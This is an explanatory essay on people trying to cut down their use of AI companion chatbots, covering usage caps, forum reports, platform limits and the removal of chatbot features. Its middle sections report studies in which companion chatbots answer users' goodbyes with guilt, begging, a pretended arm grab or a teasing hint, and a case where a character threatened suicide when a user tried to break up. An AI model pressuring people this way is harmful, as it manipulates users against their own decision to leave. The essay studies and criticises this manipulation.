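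He also has to choose the right kind of limit. With a cap of two hours a day, he could still chat from midnight until two and get no more sleep than before. A midnight cutoff would still leave him two hours to chat, from ten until twelve, before going to bed.

Most people who try to cut down have no such tools and just delete the app. Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries in which people rated what they had tried. The most common approach was to reduce or stop use, often by deleting the app or account. People rated it helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. One person had repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account and still could not stop, and another reinstalled the app each time.

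People reported better results from replacing the chatbot with something else, but what worked seemed to depend on how they had used it. Shen and colleagues distinguished people who lose themselves in role-play from "companion users", who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. Role-players described hobbies or similar activities, such as drawing, gaming or writing stories, as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Making real connections helped in all four entries from companion users who had tried it and in none of the three from role-players.

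The last comparison rests on seven entries. If their verdicts were random, a split this clean would occur about once in 35 times, but the researchers compared several strategies and types of user, so one such coincidence would not be surprising. The idea is still worth testing. A teenager who spends her evenings directing a fantasy story may miss the story more than the company, and a youth club would not replace the story.

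Forum posts are a poor guide to how often a strategy works. People who quit easily may never post, and those who have failed may keep coming back for advice. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two forums about AI harms by main theme. They counted 153 about relapse, recovery and support, and 72 about coping, harm reduction and self-help. The posts show that people want to discuss relapse, but the counts don't measure how many eventually cut down.

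### Replies that delay a goodbye

Some people who try to log off find that the chatbot's reply makes it harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three collections included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. So a company often gets a clear signal that someone is about to leave.

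The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve wellbeing, used none.

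De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

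| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints at one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

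The hint was the most effective tactic, and it did not raise people's intention to stop using the app. Complaining that the user was leaving already did not significantly raise that intention either, but it kept people for less than half as long as the hint did. A company that monitored user complaints would catch the begging and the grabbing but could easily miss the hint.

The hint made people curious, while the other replies made some of them angry, and angry people wrote more. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of the people whose later messages the researchers read, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. Others were polite, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself. Reactance can therefore prolong a conversation, because the user keeps writing to insist that they are free to leave.

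The effects were small, and the participants had little at stake. They said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and even the hint kept them only about 80 seconds longer than a plain goodbye. Someone who depends on the chatbot might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore such replies. The audit also can't show why the apps behave this way. A company may have instructed the model to plead, or the model may have learned to do so from romantic fiction. The results for Flourish show that the pleading is avoidable in either case.

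People who date an AI companion can find it hard to leave. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had done so, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it told her that it would kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure in a book, which may explain the threat but did not make it less frightening. A second woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. One man left the app Kindroid and went back because his companions' moving faces seemed so alive.

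A sample of sixteen people can't show how common such experiences are, especially as the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships. But Chen and Hiniker's first recommendation, that companion chatbots accept the end of a relationship gracefully, doesn't depend on how common they are. Unlike a cap or a ban, this takes away nothing users would want to keep, so it should provoke little reactance. It also helps people who have already decided to stop and would learn nothing new from a reminder.

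### Limits that someone else sets

Platforms already restrict use when doing so makes them money. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a free daily allowance of messages. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and winning him back used up the allowance so fast that she had to buy more. A limit that users can pay to lift stops those who can't afford to pay, and they may not be the people the chatbot is harming.

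A limit meant to protect people can also fail to do so. Character.AI's two-hour daily cap for under-18s would still have let Ella talk to Kai from midnight to 2 a.m.

The company's own figures can then overstate how much a cap reduces use. Suppose the man spends four hours a night on one app, which caps him at two, and he moves 90 minutes to another. The first company records a 50% fall, but his total use has fallen by only 12.5%, from four hours to three and a half.

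People differ in how much protection they need. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI for tasks such as asking about symptoms. They interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from relatives and doctors. Some systems limited what the AI would do or brought a carer into decisions. These protections supported people with severe impairment but restricted people with mild impairment who could have decided for themselves.

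Complaints did not reliably show who had lost out. As impairment worsened, people were less able to notice a restriction or object to it, so conflicts over safety and autonomy became harder to see. The study did not concern over-reliance on companions, and most heavy chatbot users have no such impairment. But the finding gives companies reason to be wary of judging a limit by how many users protest.

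A company could try to restrict only the people who need it, but an automatic detector would wrongly flag many others. Restricting everyone avoids that problem, but a widower who sleeps well and sees his friends would lose his evening chats too. As a compromise, the platform might close at midnight by default and let adults choose another time in advance. This would stop people who stay up because they lose track of time, while leaving others free to opt out.

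### When the company takes the chatbot away

Adults can't opt out when a company removes a feature. Research cited by De Freitas and colleagues found that users reported reactions resembling grief after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. The app still worked, so they were reacting to a change in how their companion behaved. Teenagers on Character.AI lost more when the company ended their open-ended chats, and some wrote that they had lost the only one who listened.

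Their distress was real, and it could be dangerous for someone with no other support. But it doesn't show that the chatbot had been good for them. In the British trial described earlier, people felt sadder at parting from relationship-seeking chatbots, although a month with those chatbots hadn't measurably improved their wellbeing. Distress doesn't show over-reliance either, since people can grieve for something that did them good.

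Protests also leave out most of the people affected. Suppose a company closes its chats to 10,000 teenagers, and 300 of them post angry messages. Another 2,000 start sleeping an hour longer but don't mention it, since few people post about getting more sleep. Another 100 lose their only confidant and tell nobody. Someone reading the posts would miss both the largest benefit and perhaps the worst harm. These numbers are invented, and the real balance could go either way.

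An age limit makes it possible to test the effect of losing access fairly well. A boy two months short of 18 differs little from one who turned 18 two months ago, except that only the younger one loses access. Researchers could ask both groups about sleep, loneliness and school over the following weeks. They would also need to ask about other chatbots, because a boy who moves to a less careful app may end up worse off while the first company's records list him as having stopped. The results would apply to 17-year-olds and might not hold for Ella, who is 14. Boys who had lied about their age would also make the comparison less accurate.

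Companies that remove a chatbot could reduce the shock by announcing the date several weeks ahead, shortening the permitted hours in steps, and letting users keep a copy of their conversations. Advance notice would give users time to prepare and to say goodbye, as many participants in the British trial chose to do. A role-player could continue the story on paper, while a teenager who confides only in the chatbot would need to find a person to talk to before the date arrives.
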